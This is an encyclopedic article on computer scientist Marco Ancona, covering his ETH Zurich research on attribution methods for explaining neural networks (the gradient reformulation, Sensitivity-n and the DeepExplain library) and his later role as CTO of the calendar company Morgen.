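# Marco Ancona: his life, his ETH Zurich research on explaining neural networks, and his later career

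## Education, doctorate, career and stated views

Marco Ancona is a computer scientist and software entrepreneur. He wrote his doctoral thesis (2020) at ETH Zurich on explaining the outputs of neural networks. He then co-founded Morgen, a Zurich company that makes a calendar and planning app, and became its chief technology officer.

In his best-known paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, he and three co-authors showed that four popular explanation methods are closely related, and proposed a test, Sensitivity-n, for comparing them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a review of ways to compute one kind of explanation, includes his later algorithm, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP).

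### The problem he worked on

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes a list of numbers, the input features, and returns one or more numbers. In a photograph the features are pixel values, and in a text they can be components of the numerical vectors that represent words. A network that recognises handwritten digits returns ten scores, one per digit, so anyone who wants an explanation must first choose one score, the target output, to explain. People usually choose the score of the highest-scoring class, but Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, point out that one can also choose a class the network did not predict, to see which features counted for or against it.

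Reading a model's millions of weights tells a doctor very little about why one scan got a high score. An attribution method partly explains the score by giving each input feature a number for its contribution to the target output. A positive number means that the feature raised the output, and a negative one means that it lowered it. For images, researchers usually display these numbers as a heatmap over the picture.

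The obvious candidate for such a number is the gradient, the set of derivatives of the output with respect to each feature. A derivative measures how fast the output changes when one feature moves a little and the others stay put. Software for training networks computes gradients anyway, so they cost almost nothing. But they answer a different question from the one most people have in mind, and Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a small investment example to show it. Suppose that capital after ten years depends on two investments:

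$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar is better put into the second investment. But if the investor had put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the total would be 115,000. The first would have contributed 105,000 and the second 10,000, which reverses the ranking. (The paper prints 1,000 for the second contribution, evidently a slip, since the two must add up to 115,000.) The authors call the derivatives a local answer and the contributions a global one. Both concern a single input, so "global" does not mean an explanation of the whole model.

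The figure of 105,000 also depends on the baseline, the input value that stands for a feature being absent. Here the baseline is an investment of zero. If the investor would have put 90,000 into the first fund anyway and nothing into the second, those amounts could serve as the baseline instead. The first fund's contribution would then drop to 10,500, about the same as the second's, with the same model and input. An attribution therefore means little until one knows its baseline. Researchers often use zero, which in many image tasks is a black pixel.

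In a linear model like this one, all the methods that Ancona and his co-authors compared give the same answer when the baseline is zero. Real networks are not linear. For example, an output might rise with a feature until both reach 1, then stay flat. At a feature value of 2, the gradient is zero, yet removing the feature would take the output from 1 to 0. Features also interact. A pixel may matter only if its neighbours are bright, and then there is no single obvious way to divide the credit. Much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from how they handle these two complications.

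### The doctorate

Ancona did his doctorate in the Department of Computer Science at ETH, in the laboratory of Markus Gross. Gross is also chief scientist at the Walt Disney studios, according to *Why did we invest in time management application Morgen.so?* (2023) by VI Partners, a Swiss venture-capital firm that later backed Ancona's company. In a 2022 comment on the *Morgen* page of Product Hunt, a site where developers present new software, Ancona wrote that he had started the doctorate five years earlier, or about 2017. In his Product Hunt profile, *Marco Ancona*, he mentions five years of AI research at ETH and programming since the age of ten. Five years do not fit between 2017 and his 2020 thesis, so either he is counting research outside the doctorate or one of the two recollections is approximate. VI Partners describes both leaders of the company as ETH graduates; Ancona's documented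 degree is the doctorate.

The thesis, *Attribution Methods for Interpreting and Optimizing Deep Neural Networks*, has three parts. The first compares existing attribution methods, proves when they coincide or approximate one another, and fits them into a single framework that also makes some of them easier to program, as in Ancona's DeepExplain software. The second asks what properties an attribution method ought to have. Ancona argues that the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing out a joint gain, is an ideal candidate. Because exact Shapley values take far too long to compute, he develops an approximation for neural networks. The third part uses attribution methods to score each hidden unit's contribution, so that an engineer can delete the units that contribute least and run a smaller network with a small loss in performance.

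Each part of the thesis has a counterpart among his papers, which he wrote with a few co-authors. Enea Ceolini worked at the Institute of Neuroinformatics, which the University of Zurich and ETH run jointly. Cengiz Öztireli was at ETH for the first paper and at Disney Research Zurich for the second. He had moved to the University of Cambridge by the time of *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2020). Gross co-authored everything except the thesis. The table follows Ancona's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, and merges preprints with the published versions of the same work.

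| Year | Work | Co-authors | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks (2017 preprint under another title) | Ceolini, Öztireli, Gross | Conference paper, ICLR |
| 2019 | Gradient-Based Attribution Methods | Ceolini, Öztireli, Gross | Book chapter |
| 2019 | Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Value Approximation | Öztireli, Gross | Conference paper, ICML |
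| 2020 | Shapley Value as Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning | Öztireli, Gross | Preprint |
| 2020 | Attribution Methods for Interpreting and Optimizing Deep Neural Networks | none | Doctoral thesis |
| 2021 | MineTime Insight: Visualizing Meeting Habits to Promote Informed Scheduling Decisions | Beyeler, Gross, Günther | Journal article |

The last entry looks out of place beside the others. It belongs to the calendar that Ancona was building at the same time.

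### From MineTime to Morgen

Ancona wrote on Product Hunt that the calendar began with his own search for a calendar program. He trained his models on Linux machines and wanted one that worked on Linux with Exchange, Microsoft's mail and calendar server. He searched for hours and found none. A friend recommended a program called Zapdos, and Ancona said he spent far too long looking for it before he realised it was a joke. He decided that if he ever built a productivity tool, it would run on everyone's platform.

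His co-founder, David Tedaldi, gives a different account in Ness Labs' *Master Your Time and Productivity with David Tedaldi, CEO of Morgen*. He describes the doctorate as research on applying AI to scheduling, and the calendar, MineTime, as the app Ancona developed to test his models with real users. Taken literally, this does not match the thesis, whose three parts all deal with attribution. The two accounts are still compatible. There was a research project around the calendar, and Ancona, replying to a user elsewhere on Product Hunt's *Morgen* page, called the trouble with multiple platforms "one of the reasons why Morgen started".

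ETH and the Swiss Innovation Agency paid for that project, according to Linux Uprising's *MineTime* (2018). The agency's predecessor, the Swiss Commission for Technology and Innovation, had partly funded the 2017 attribution paper. Ancona and his co-authors thank Tedaldi for feedback in that paper. The project and the paper therefore shared people and public funding, though not necessarily a grant.

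By September 2018, MineTime ran on Windows, macOS and Linux and showed Google, Outlook, Exchange and iCloud calendars in one window. Users could type an appointment in plain English. For group meetings, the app took into account everyone's agendas, habits and preferences. This required data, and MineTime collected some information, partly for academic research. Users who turned collection off lost some features. Version 1.6.0 reduced this trade-off a year later. Linux Uprising's *Multi-Calendar Desktop App MineTime 1.6.0 Adds New Scheduling Assistant* (2019) reports that the new assistant worked without a cloud service and based its suggestions on past scheduling habits, using only the calendars on the user's machine.

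The 2018 app already gave users statistics about their schedules, such as average meeting time and how often an event had moved. Ancona, Beyeler and colleagues (2021) researched this kind of feedback in *MineTime Insight*. They observe that many academic papers had tried to make scheduling meetings faster or automatic, but few had helped people review how they had spent their meeting time. Their tool presents personal calendar data in several coordinated views and requires no knowledge of data analysis. They applied it to an executive manager's calendar, then ran an informal user study and a field study. The results suggest that people perceived the displays as easy to understand and helpful for changing their scheduling habits. They don't show whether anyone went on to hold fewer or shorter meetings, and an informal study would be weak evidence of that. Ancona, Beyeler and colleagues (2020)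 presented the work at IEEE VIS, a visualisation conference, in October 2020.

Tedaldi and Ancona first tried a software venture together straight after high school, without success. While Ancona was at ETH, Tedaldi worked on machine learning at Cisco, and the two kept building projects on the side. Eventually they dropped a health-technology project, quit their jobs and renamed MineTime "Morgen". startup.ch's *Morgen AG* dates the company's founding to April 2021. Gross joined them as the third co-founder and adviser. Tedaldi recalls that they found their first few thousand users in niches that larger competitors neglected, especially Linux.

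In July 2022 Morgen raised its first outside money, reported as 1 million in either Swiss francs or US dollars. VI Partners' *Morgen raises CHF 1 million in pre-seed funding to revolutionize time management* (2022) gives francs in its headline and dollars in its text. Startupticker.ch, a Swiss start-up news service, also gives both, while Tedaldi (2022) gives dollars in *Funding Announcement*. The two currencies were within a few per cent of each other that month, so the difference is small. VI Partners led the round, and a smaller investor, New Forge, took part along with two private investors and an accelerator. Morgen had five employees at the time and, by its own count, thousands of paying subscribers. It released phone apps in September, which Brenna Donoghue (2022) announced for the company in *The rundown*.

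Ancona has since presented two more products for automating work with calendars. He called TimeTo the "Zapier of Time", after a service for connecting web apps, while Morgen Assist lets users write or adapt their own workflows. In a candid Product Hunt comment around 2025, he congratulated the makers of a tool for guiding new users and wrote that "user activation is still a challenge for us" after years of work on it. The company's marketing suggests that it has grown. Morgen's *Designed for Linux, Available Multi-Platform* invites readers to join more than 248,000 others, though this figure does not separate active or paying users from the rest. As of March 2026, VI Partners' *What is Morgen?* still listed Ancona as co-founder and chief technology officer.

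### Stated views

Ancona's published views on AI in general come mostly from the introductions to his research. His thesis begins with the use of opaque models in healthcare, hiring, criminal risk assessment and self-driving cars. He argues that opacity in these areas matters for security, ethics, robustness and scientific understanding. He wanted people to know how the models work, avoid unintended bias and protect predictions from deliberate manipulation, and he expected transparency to become crucial within the decade.

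This is a stronger argument for transparency than for attribution in particular. An attribution could show that a hiring model relied on an applicant's postcode in one decision. It would not, on its own, show whether the model does so in general, and it would not protect anyone from manipulation. Ancona seems to have been aware of these limits, since he ends the thesis by discussing the advantages and drawbacks of attribution methods compared with other transparency techniques.

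He was also wary of explanations that merely look right. Researchers often judged attribution methods by inspecting heatmaps, and in the 2017 paper Ancona and colleagues objected that people prefer explanations close to their own expectations. People may therefore rate a method that accurately shows a network's odd behaviour below one that produces a tidier picture. Ancona and colleagues thought the field needed a better theoretical understanding of existing methods. Two years later, they cited work in which visually appealing explanations had turned out to be unreliable or misleading. They proposed stating in advance the properties that an explanation must have, and choosing a method that provably has them.

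Ancona has made no known public statement on AI risk or AI governance. He comes closest in the introduction to the 2019 paper, where he and his co-authors mention the European "right to explanation". They read it as a demand for transparency in automated decisions that deeply affect people's lives, and note that it affects the adoption of black-box models in some domains. They use it to motivate technical work and propose no policy.

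Ancona says little about his move to time management. On his Product Hunt profile, he describes a lasting passion for "building products that people love" and says he wants to give everyone more visibility and control over their time, "the most important resource we have". He expresses no disappointment with research. When he presented Morgen Assist, he focused on how awkward time is to handle in software, citing time zones, recurring events, read-only invitations and outdated interfaces between programs.

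MineTime Insight was already meant to give people visibility and control, letting them look at the evidence and decide what to change. The company has kept that aim. Morgen's AI Planner proposes a daily plan and waits for the user to accept or adjust it. Tedaldi told Ness Labs that it should be "an assistant, not an autopilot", and later told TheSweetBits that users see a preview before anything changes, so that they know what changed and why. He justifies the design by comparing it to human executive assistants, who still check with their boss after years in the job. One could also see a similarity to Ancona's research, although the statements are Tedaldi's.

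## Four explanation methods rewritten as gradients, and the DeepExplain software

By 2017 researchers had attribution methods that worked quite differently but often produced surprisingly similar heatmaps. In the ICLR paper, Ancona and colleagues investigated why. They showed that a programmer can compute four methods that work backwards from the output using the chain rule from calculus, changing only one term in it. They also included a fifth method, Occlusion-1, which removes features and measures how the output changes.

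### The five methods

In the formulas below, $S(x)$ is the target output for the input $x$, $\bar{x}$ is the baseline, and $R_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$.

Occlusion-1 is the most direct of the five. It sets one feature to zero, runs the network again and records how far the output drops:

$$R_i = S(x) - S(x_{[x_i=0]})$$

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced the idea in 2014 by sliding a grey patch over an image. The result depends heavily on the patch's size. In one example from Ancona and colleagues, the heatmap concentrates on the main subject only when the patches are large. The method is also slow, because the network needs an extra run for every feature.

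Gradient × Input needs only one pass forward through the network and one pass back:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues proposed it in 2016 as a way to sharpen heatmaps. Its weakness is that it uses only the slope at the input. In the earlier example, where the output rises to 1 and then stays flat, it therefore gives zero to a feature with the value 2, although that feature produces the whole output.

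Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, fixes this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\tilde{x})}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}=\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change. Integrated Gradients attributions always add up to $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness.

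The other two methods pass a score back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron $j$ adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j$. It then applies a nonlinear function $f$ to produce its activation, $x_j = f(z_j)$. The function $f$ is often the ReLU, which returns $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise.

Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015. The target neuron starts with a "relevance" $r$ equal to its own output, and every other output neuron starts with zero. Under the epsilon rule, each neuron then receives a share of the relevance above it, in proportion to what it fed in:

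$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\; r_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The relevance that reaches the input layer is the attribution.

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside and Anshul Kundaje (2017), works in a similar way but passes back differences from the baseline. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records every activation. The target neuron starts with $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$, and the Rescale rule distributes it:

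$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}(x_i - \bar{x}_i)}{z_j - \bar{z}_j}\; r_j$$

Nothing in these two rules mentions a derivative.

### Changing one term in the chain rule

To find the derivative of an output with respect to an input, one can follow every path that connects them. Along each path one multiplies the weights $w$ by the slopes $f'(z)$ of the nonlinearities, and then one adds up the paths. Ancona and colleagues kept this procedure but allowed some other function $g(z)$ in place of $f'(z)$:

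$$\frac{\partial^g S(x)}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths}} \Big(\prod w \prod g(z)\Big)$$

Their first proposition is that ε-LRP equals the input times this modified derivative, with

$$g^{LRP}(z) = \frac{f(z)}{z}$$

The proof is an induction from the output downwards, and it ignores $\epsilon$ as negligibly small. The target neuron $c$ has relevance $f(z_c)$. By the epsilon rule, neuron $j$ in the layer below receives

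$$r_j = f(z_c)\,\frac{w_{cj}x_j}{z_c} = \frac{f(z_c)}{z_c}\,w_{cj}\,x_j$$

This is $x_j$ times a weight times $g$, so the claim holds for the first step. Now suppose it holds for some layer, so that every neuron $i$ there has relevance $r_i = x_i \cdot \partial^g S/\partial x_i$. Neuron $j$ one layer further down receives

$$r_j = \sum_i r_i\,\frac{w_{ij}x_j}{z_i} = x_j\sum_i \frac{\partial^g S}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{x_i}{z_i}\cdot w_{ij}$$

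Since $x_i = f(z_i)$, the middle factor is again $f(z_i)/z_i$. The sum is therefore the modified chain rule applied to one more layer, so $r_j = x_j \cdot \partial^g S/\partial x_j$. Repeating this step extends the result to the input.

The second proposition does the same for DeepLIFT (Rescale), which equals $x - \bar{x}$ times the modified derivative with

$$g^{DL}(z) = \frac{f(z) - f(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}}$$

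This proof is shorter because Shrikumar and colleagues had already defined DeepLIFT through "multipliers" that chain together the same way derivatives do. That left only each kind of operation to check. The multiplier is the weight for a linear layer and $g^{DL}$ for a nonlinearity.

On a graph of $f$, the ordinary derivative is the slope of the tangent at $z$. The ε-LRP ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the curve at $z$, and the DeepLIFT ratio is the slope of the line from the baseline's point on the curve to the curve at $z$. Apart from the choice of baseline, the three methods differ only in which of these slopes they use. Integrated Gradients also uses the tangent's slope, but averages it over many inputs.

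### When the methods agree

For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative, so it equals the ReLU's derivative. ε-LRP and Gradient × Input are therefore the same method in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. Ancona and colleagues credit earlier proofs of this to Shrikumar and colleagues and to Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues, both from 2016, and derive it in one line from their own first proposition.

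ε-LRP also equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and $f(0) = 0$, as with ReLU or tanh. A zero input then produces zeros all the way up, so $\bar{z}$ and $f(\bar{z})$ vanish and the two ratios match. If such a network uses only ReLUs, Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers as well. Scaling the whole input by a positive factor scales every activation by that factor, and the gradient stays constant along the line from zero.

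Even then, Occlusion-1 can disagree. For ReLU($x_1 - x_2$) at the input (2, 1), the four gradient-based methods give 2 and −1. Occlusion-1 gives 1 and −1, because the output cannot fall below zero when the first feature is removed. Similar heatmaps from several gradient-based methods are therefore weak evidence that the heatmaps are right, since the methods may be doing the same calculation. All five methods are guaranteed to agree only when the model is linear.

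When a network has biases, its attributions can also depend on how the network is built, even if the function it computes stays the same. The flat example above is one unit with $f(z) = \min(z, 1)$, and ε-LRP gives its input $x = 2$ an attribution of 2 × 1/2 = 1. One can build the same function from a ReLU as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. At $x = 2$ that ReLU outputs zero, so ε-LRP gives an attribution of zero. DeepLIFT gives 1 for both networks, though in general its attributions can depend on the construction as well. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients always give the same attributions for the same function, because they use only derivatives of the function as a whole.

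### Where ε-LRP breaks down

The rewriting also suggests why ε-LRP does badly with some nonlinearities. The sigmoid, $f(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, equals 0.5 at zero. At $z = 0.01$ it is about 0.5025, so the ratio $f(z)/z$ used by ε-LRP is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. At $z = -0.01$ the ratio is about −50. A tiny change in one neuron's input can reverse the sign of a large factor. DeepLIFT avoids this by subtracting the baseline activation first. With $\bar{z} = 0$, its ratio is 0.0025/0.01, or 0.25.

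In the experiments on handwritten digits, ε-LRP failed to give meaningful attributions with the sigmoid and with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU that equals about 0.69 at zero. The attributions were concentrated on a few pixels. Ancona and colleagues speculate that the exploding ratio is the cause, and the arithmetic makes this explanation convincing. For ReLU and tanh, the ratio stays bounded near zero even without a stabiliser.

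They did not conclude that relevance propagation in general is inferior. Leila Arras and colleagues had obtained interesting results in 2017 with an adjusted version on LSTMs, a type of network for sequences such as text. That version no longer fits the modified chain rule, so it needs its own code.

### DeepLIFT as a shortcut, and a counterexample

DeepLIFT uses the average slope of each nonlinearity between the baseline and the input. This makes it a quick approximation of Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient of the whole network. The two methods agree exactly when the network has one hidden layer and a linear output. In an example from *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the introduction to Meta's explanation library Captum, both methods give the same attributions to four decimal places on a toy network of this kind. In deeper networks, DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes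 of successive layers, whereas Integrated Gradients averages the product of the slopes, and the results generally differ. Ancona and colleagues still found DeepLIFT a good approximation in most of their tests.

It stops being one when a network multiplies activations together, as the gates in an LSTM do. Their counterexample is

$$h(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

For the input (2, 1) and a zero baseline, the output goes from 0 to 1, so complete attributions must add up to 1. For $x_1$, the first ReLU receives 1 on the input and −1 on the baseline, so its DeepLIFT slope is (1 − 0)/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The ordinary derivative of the product with respect to that ReLU is the value of the other ReLU, 1, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. The same steps for $x_2$ give 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The total is 2, twice the actual change in the output.

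Integrated Gradients moves along the points $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, and the first ReLU stays off until $\alpha$ reaches one half:

$$R_1 = 2\int_{1/2}^{1}\alpha\,d\alpha = 0.75, \qquad R_2 = \int_{1/2}^{1}(2\alpha - 1)\,d\alpha = 0.25$$

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| ε-LRP | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), as reformulated | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion-1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
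| Integrated Gradients | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

This error is not the fault of the original DeepLIFT, which was not designed for gates, as Shrikumar points out in the software's FAQ. It comes from combining DeepLIFT's slopes with the ordinary derivative of a product. Captum's source code now fixes this with a symmetric rule, taken from the SHAP library, that splits the effect of a product between its two factors. On $h$ the rule gives 0.5 and 0.5, which add up correctly but still differ from the Integrated Gradients values, so completeness alone doesn't determine how to share the credit.

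### Local and global attribution

All five methods multiply some kind of slope by the input or by its distance from the baseline. Earlier researchers had noticed that this often makes heatmaps sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the original picture. Ancona and colleagues gave a better reason for multiplying, which is that it turns a local attribution (the response to a tiny change) into a global one, as in the investment example.

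Both kinds of attribution are valid. Local attributions show which pixels to alter to fool an image classifier with an almost invisible change, but explaining why the classifier gave its answer usually requires global ones.

Occlusion-1 looks like the odd one out, as it involves no gradient, but it fits the same pattern. The drop in output equals the feature's value times the average slope as that one feature rises from zero to its final value:

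$$S(x) - S(x_{[x_i=0]}) = x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\tilde{x})}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}=x_{[x_i=\alpha x_i]}}\,d\alpha$$

With a zero baseline, Occlusion-1 therefore differs from Integrated Gradients in how it changes the features. It sets one feature to zero while the others keep their original values, whereas Integrated Gradients changes them all together. In the counterexample, removing either feature makes the output zero, so Occlusion-1 attributes the whole change to each.

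Captum's *DeepLift* has an option that switches the multiplication on or off. Its documentation describes this as a choice between global and local attribution and links to the 2018 paper. The label "local" fits only loosely, because with the multiplication off, DeepLIFT returns average slopes over the whole distance from the baseline. In the flat example, the average slope is 0.5, even though a tiny change in the input doesn't change the output.

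### DeepExplain

The rewriting had a practical use from the start. Frameworks for neural networks already contain fast, general code for the chain rule, and Google's TensorFlow lets a programmer substitute a different gradient for any operation. Ancona and colleagues print a five-line example for ε-LRP. The substitute function takes the gradient arriving from the layer above and returns `grad * op_out / (op_in + eps)`, which is the gradient times $f(z)/z$. The programmer then asks TensorFlow for the gradient as usual and multiplies it by the input. (The printed version leaves out the sign in front of $\epsilon$, so a $z$ of exactly $-\epsilon$ would still cause a division by zero.)

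Ancona's open-source package, DeepExplain, runs these methods through a single function, `explain`, which takes a method, an output and some inputs. A later version of its manual, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *DeepExplain*, lists seven methods: the five above, saliency maps and Shapley value sampling. Saliency maps show the absolute size of the gradient, so they don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. The occlusion tool can also cover larger windows.

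The methods differ widely in how much computation they need. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, so occluding one pixel at a time takes 784 extra runs of the network. Integrated Gradients uses 100 steps by default, whatever the image size. Shapley value sampling with 100 samples per feature would take 78,400 runs.

The manual repeats the paper's warnings, recommending ε-LRP only with ReLU or tanh and telling users not to apply DeepLIFT to networks with multiplicative units. It also warns that DeepExplain's ε-LRP and DeepLIFT results may differ slightly from those of the original implementations. According to Shrikumar's DeepLIFT FAQ, DeepExplain exactly matches DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule for linear layers, convolutions and single-input nonlinearities. For products of activations, it uses the ordinary gradient, as in the counterexample, and the attributions will probably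 not add up. The same can happen with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values, though Shrikumar had not found this a serious problem in practice.

DeepExplain also lacks DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, which its inventors developed for cases such as the minimum of two numbers. A network can compute the minimum as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At (3, 2) with a zero baseline, the Rescale rule gives 0 to the first number and 2 to the second, although setting either one to zero would make the output zero. Ancona's approach of overriding gradients is convenient, but it offers no easy way to implement RevealCancel.

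DeepExplain supports only version 1 of TensorFlow, where the user first builds a graph of operations and then runs it. The user must build or rebuild the model inside DeepExplain's own context, because TensorFlow attaches the substitute gradients as it creates each operation. Version 2 normally runs operations immediately. Ecosyste.ms lists a proposed patch for version 2, but it works only with immediate execution switched off and has not been merged. An older manual, preserved in a copy of DeepExplain, describes PyTorch support as planned; the later manual no longer mentions it. Both describe the package as in active development. In November 2024, however, awesome.facts.dev's *DeepExplain* dated the last change to about four years earlier, around the time Ancona finished his doctorate. It also listed 734 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks, a respectable number for research code.

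DeepExplain's two main successors are Captum, for PyTorch users, and SHAP. *Captum* (2020) names DeepExplain among the earlier frameworks that had unified attribution methods but did not support PyTorch well enough. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* lists every method in DeepExplain except ε-LRP, along with many others, and Captum's developers credit the gradient formulation in its DeepLIFT implementation to Ancona and colleagues. According to SHAP's documentation, its DeepExplainer averages DeepLIFT-style attributions over many baselines. Shrikumar said that DeepExplainer was inspired by Ancona's work. He recommended DeepExplainer for networks with gates or for work with many baselines, and DeepExplain for large numbers of inputs with few baselines.

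These libraries inherited a weakness of the technique: they need a list of the nonlinear operations whose gradients they should override, and they treat any operation missing from the list as linear. The user gets a plausible heatmap and no error message. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a guide for a genomics library, demonstrates this on a network that predicts where a protein binds to DNA. One custom layer was missing from the list, and the sum of the attributions differed from the required total by 0.66 to 1.40. After the developers separated out the layer's nonlinear part and added it to the list, the discrepancy fell to about one ten-millionth.

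## Sensitivity-n, a test for comparing explanations

When a heatmap looks odd, the network or the explanation may be at fault. Viewers tend to favour explanations that match their expectations, so Ancona and colleagues wanted to compare attributions with the network's behaviour without relying on human judgement.

They illustrate the difficulty with a handwritten zero and a network that uses sigmoids. Integrated Gradients gives high attributions to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and Occlusion-1 does not. The Integrated Gradients heatmap looks more convincing because it is less scattered and a hole in the middle is a good clue that the digit is a zero. To compare the two rankings, they set pixels to zero one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked the target output. It changed faster with Occlusion-1's ranking at first, but Integrated Gradients was ahead after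 about 20 pixels.

Their explanation is that the pixels in the middle hardly matter individually but do matter together. Occlusion-1 tests each pixel alone, so it misses the joint effect. The scaling of the images probably contributed. Background pixels had the value −1 and strokes the value 1, so setting the middle pixels to zero to "remove" them filled the hole in the digit with mid-grey.

### The property and its limits

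Sensitivity-n turns this comparison into a definition. A method satisfies it if, for every set $T$ of $n$ features, the attributions of those features add up to the change in output when all of them are set to zero:

$$\sum_{i \in T} R_i = S(x) - S(x_{[x_T=0]})$$

If $n$ equals $N$, the total number of features, there is only one such set, and the condition is completeness with a zero baseline. Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction, and Integrated Gradients satisfies Sensitivity-N.

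No method can satisfy the condition for every $n$ on every network. The earlier counterexample $h$, a product of two ReLUs, outputs 1 at the input (2, 1). Removing either feature reduces the output to 0, so Sensitivity-1 requires an attribution of 1 for each. Removing both also reduces it to 0, so Sensitivity-2 requires the attributions to add up to 1. Both requirements can't be met, because one number per feature can't represent that the two features work only as a pair. Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity-1 here, and Integrated Gradients satisfies Sensitivity-2.

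Redundant features cause the opposite conflict. In *Interpreting Interpretations*, Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) discuss a model that returns the larger of two inputs, both equal to 1. Removing either one changes nothing, so Sensitivity-1 requires both attributions to be zero, even though removing both inputs reduces the output to zero. Each input is sufficient for the output, so neither is necessary. When Wang and colleagues scored attribution methods separately on how well they rank necessary and sufficient pixels, no method was best at both.

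Ancona and colleagues' Proposition 4 states that the methods they compared satisfy Sensitivity-n for all $n$ if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task. The "if" part is correct, but the "only if" part goes slightly too far. The proof assumes that every nonlinear model has two features that interact, which would prevent the methods from passing for every $n$. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is nonlinear once inputs can be negative, yet all five methods pass for every $n$ because each feature contributes independently of the other.

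### The 2018 experiments

Since a perfect score was not possible, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came. For a given input and $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and computed the sum of the attributions and the actual change in output for each set. They took the Pearson correlation between these two quantities, which is 1 when the quantities rise and fall together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. They averaged the result over about 1,000 inputs per dataset and repeated this for values of $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the features.

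| Data | Networks | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Fully connected and convolutional, each with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus | 97.9–99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Convolutional, ReLU | 80.5% |
| ImageNet-style photographs | Inception V3, already trained | 95.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Shallow fully connected network; LSTM | 87.3% each |

Occlusion-1 was best at finding the few most important features. Its correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew in every experiment, though on simple models it stayed fairly high even for medium-sized sets. Ancona and his co-authors recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or ε-LRP for measuring the joint effect of many features.

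Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had almost the same scores on most networks, which is the main evidence for using DeepLIFT as a faster substitute for Integrated Gradients. Their scores differed on the LSTM, as the counterexample suggests. On the shallow review classifier, which added up the words with little use of context, all the methods agreed, with correlations near the maximum for almost every $n$.

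The results were worse on Inception V3, the largest network, where all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel counted for or against the class. Ancona and his co-authors blame this for the speckled look of the methods' heatmaps.

The correlation is a weaker test than the property itself. At $n = N$ there is only one set and nothing to correlate, so the experiments never measured completeness. The correlation also stays the same if one doubles every attribution or adds the same amount to each. A method whose attributions were all positive could therefore still score near 1, which weakens Ancona and colleagues' use of such scores as evidence that the methods correctly report negative evidence. The digit experiment supports their conclusion better, because the target output rose when they removed pixels with negative attributions.

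### Objections to removing features

An ordinary network cannot leave a feature out. If a pixel is set to zero, the network still processes it as input, and the altered image may look unlike anything in the training data. In an appendix, Ancona and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, calling the zero baseline reasonable "although arbitrary" and noting that a network cannot tell a missing feature from one that happens to be zero. An alternative was to average over plausible values for the missing pixels, but they judged this extremely slow, only marginally better and limited to images.

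Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) put the objection more strongly in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. Masking can make an image so unlike normal data that the network's output becomes arbitrary. A falling score may then reflect how unusual the image is more than how much information it has lost. They limited this effect in one of their own tests by masking at most 15% of the pixels, whereas Sensitivity-n masks up to 80% and is far more exposed to it.

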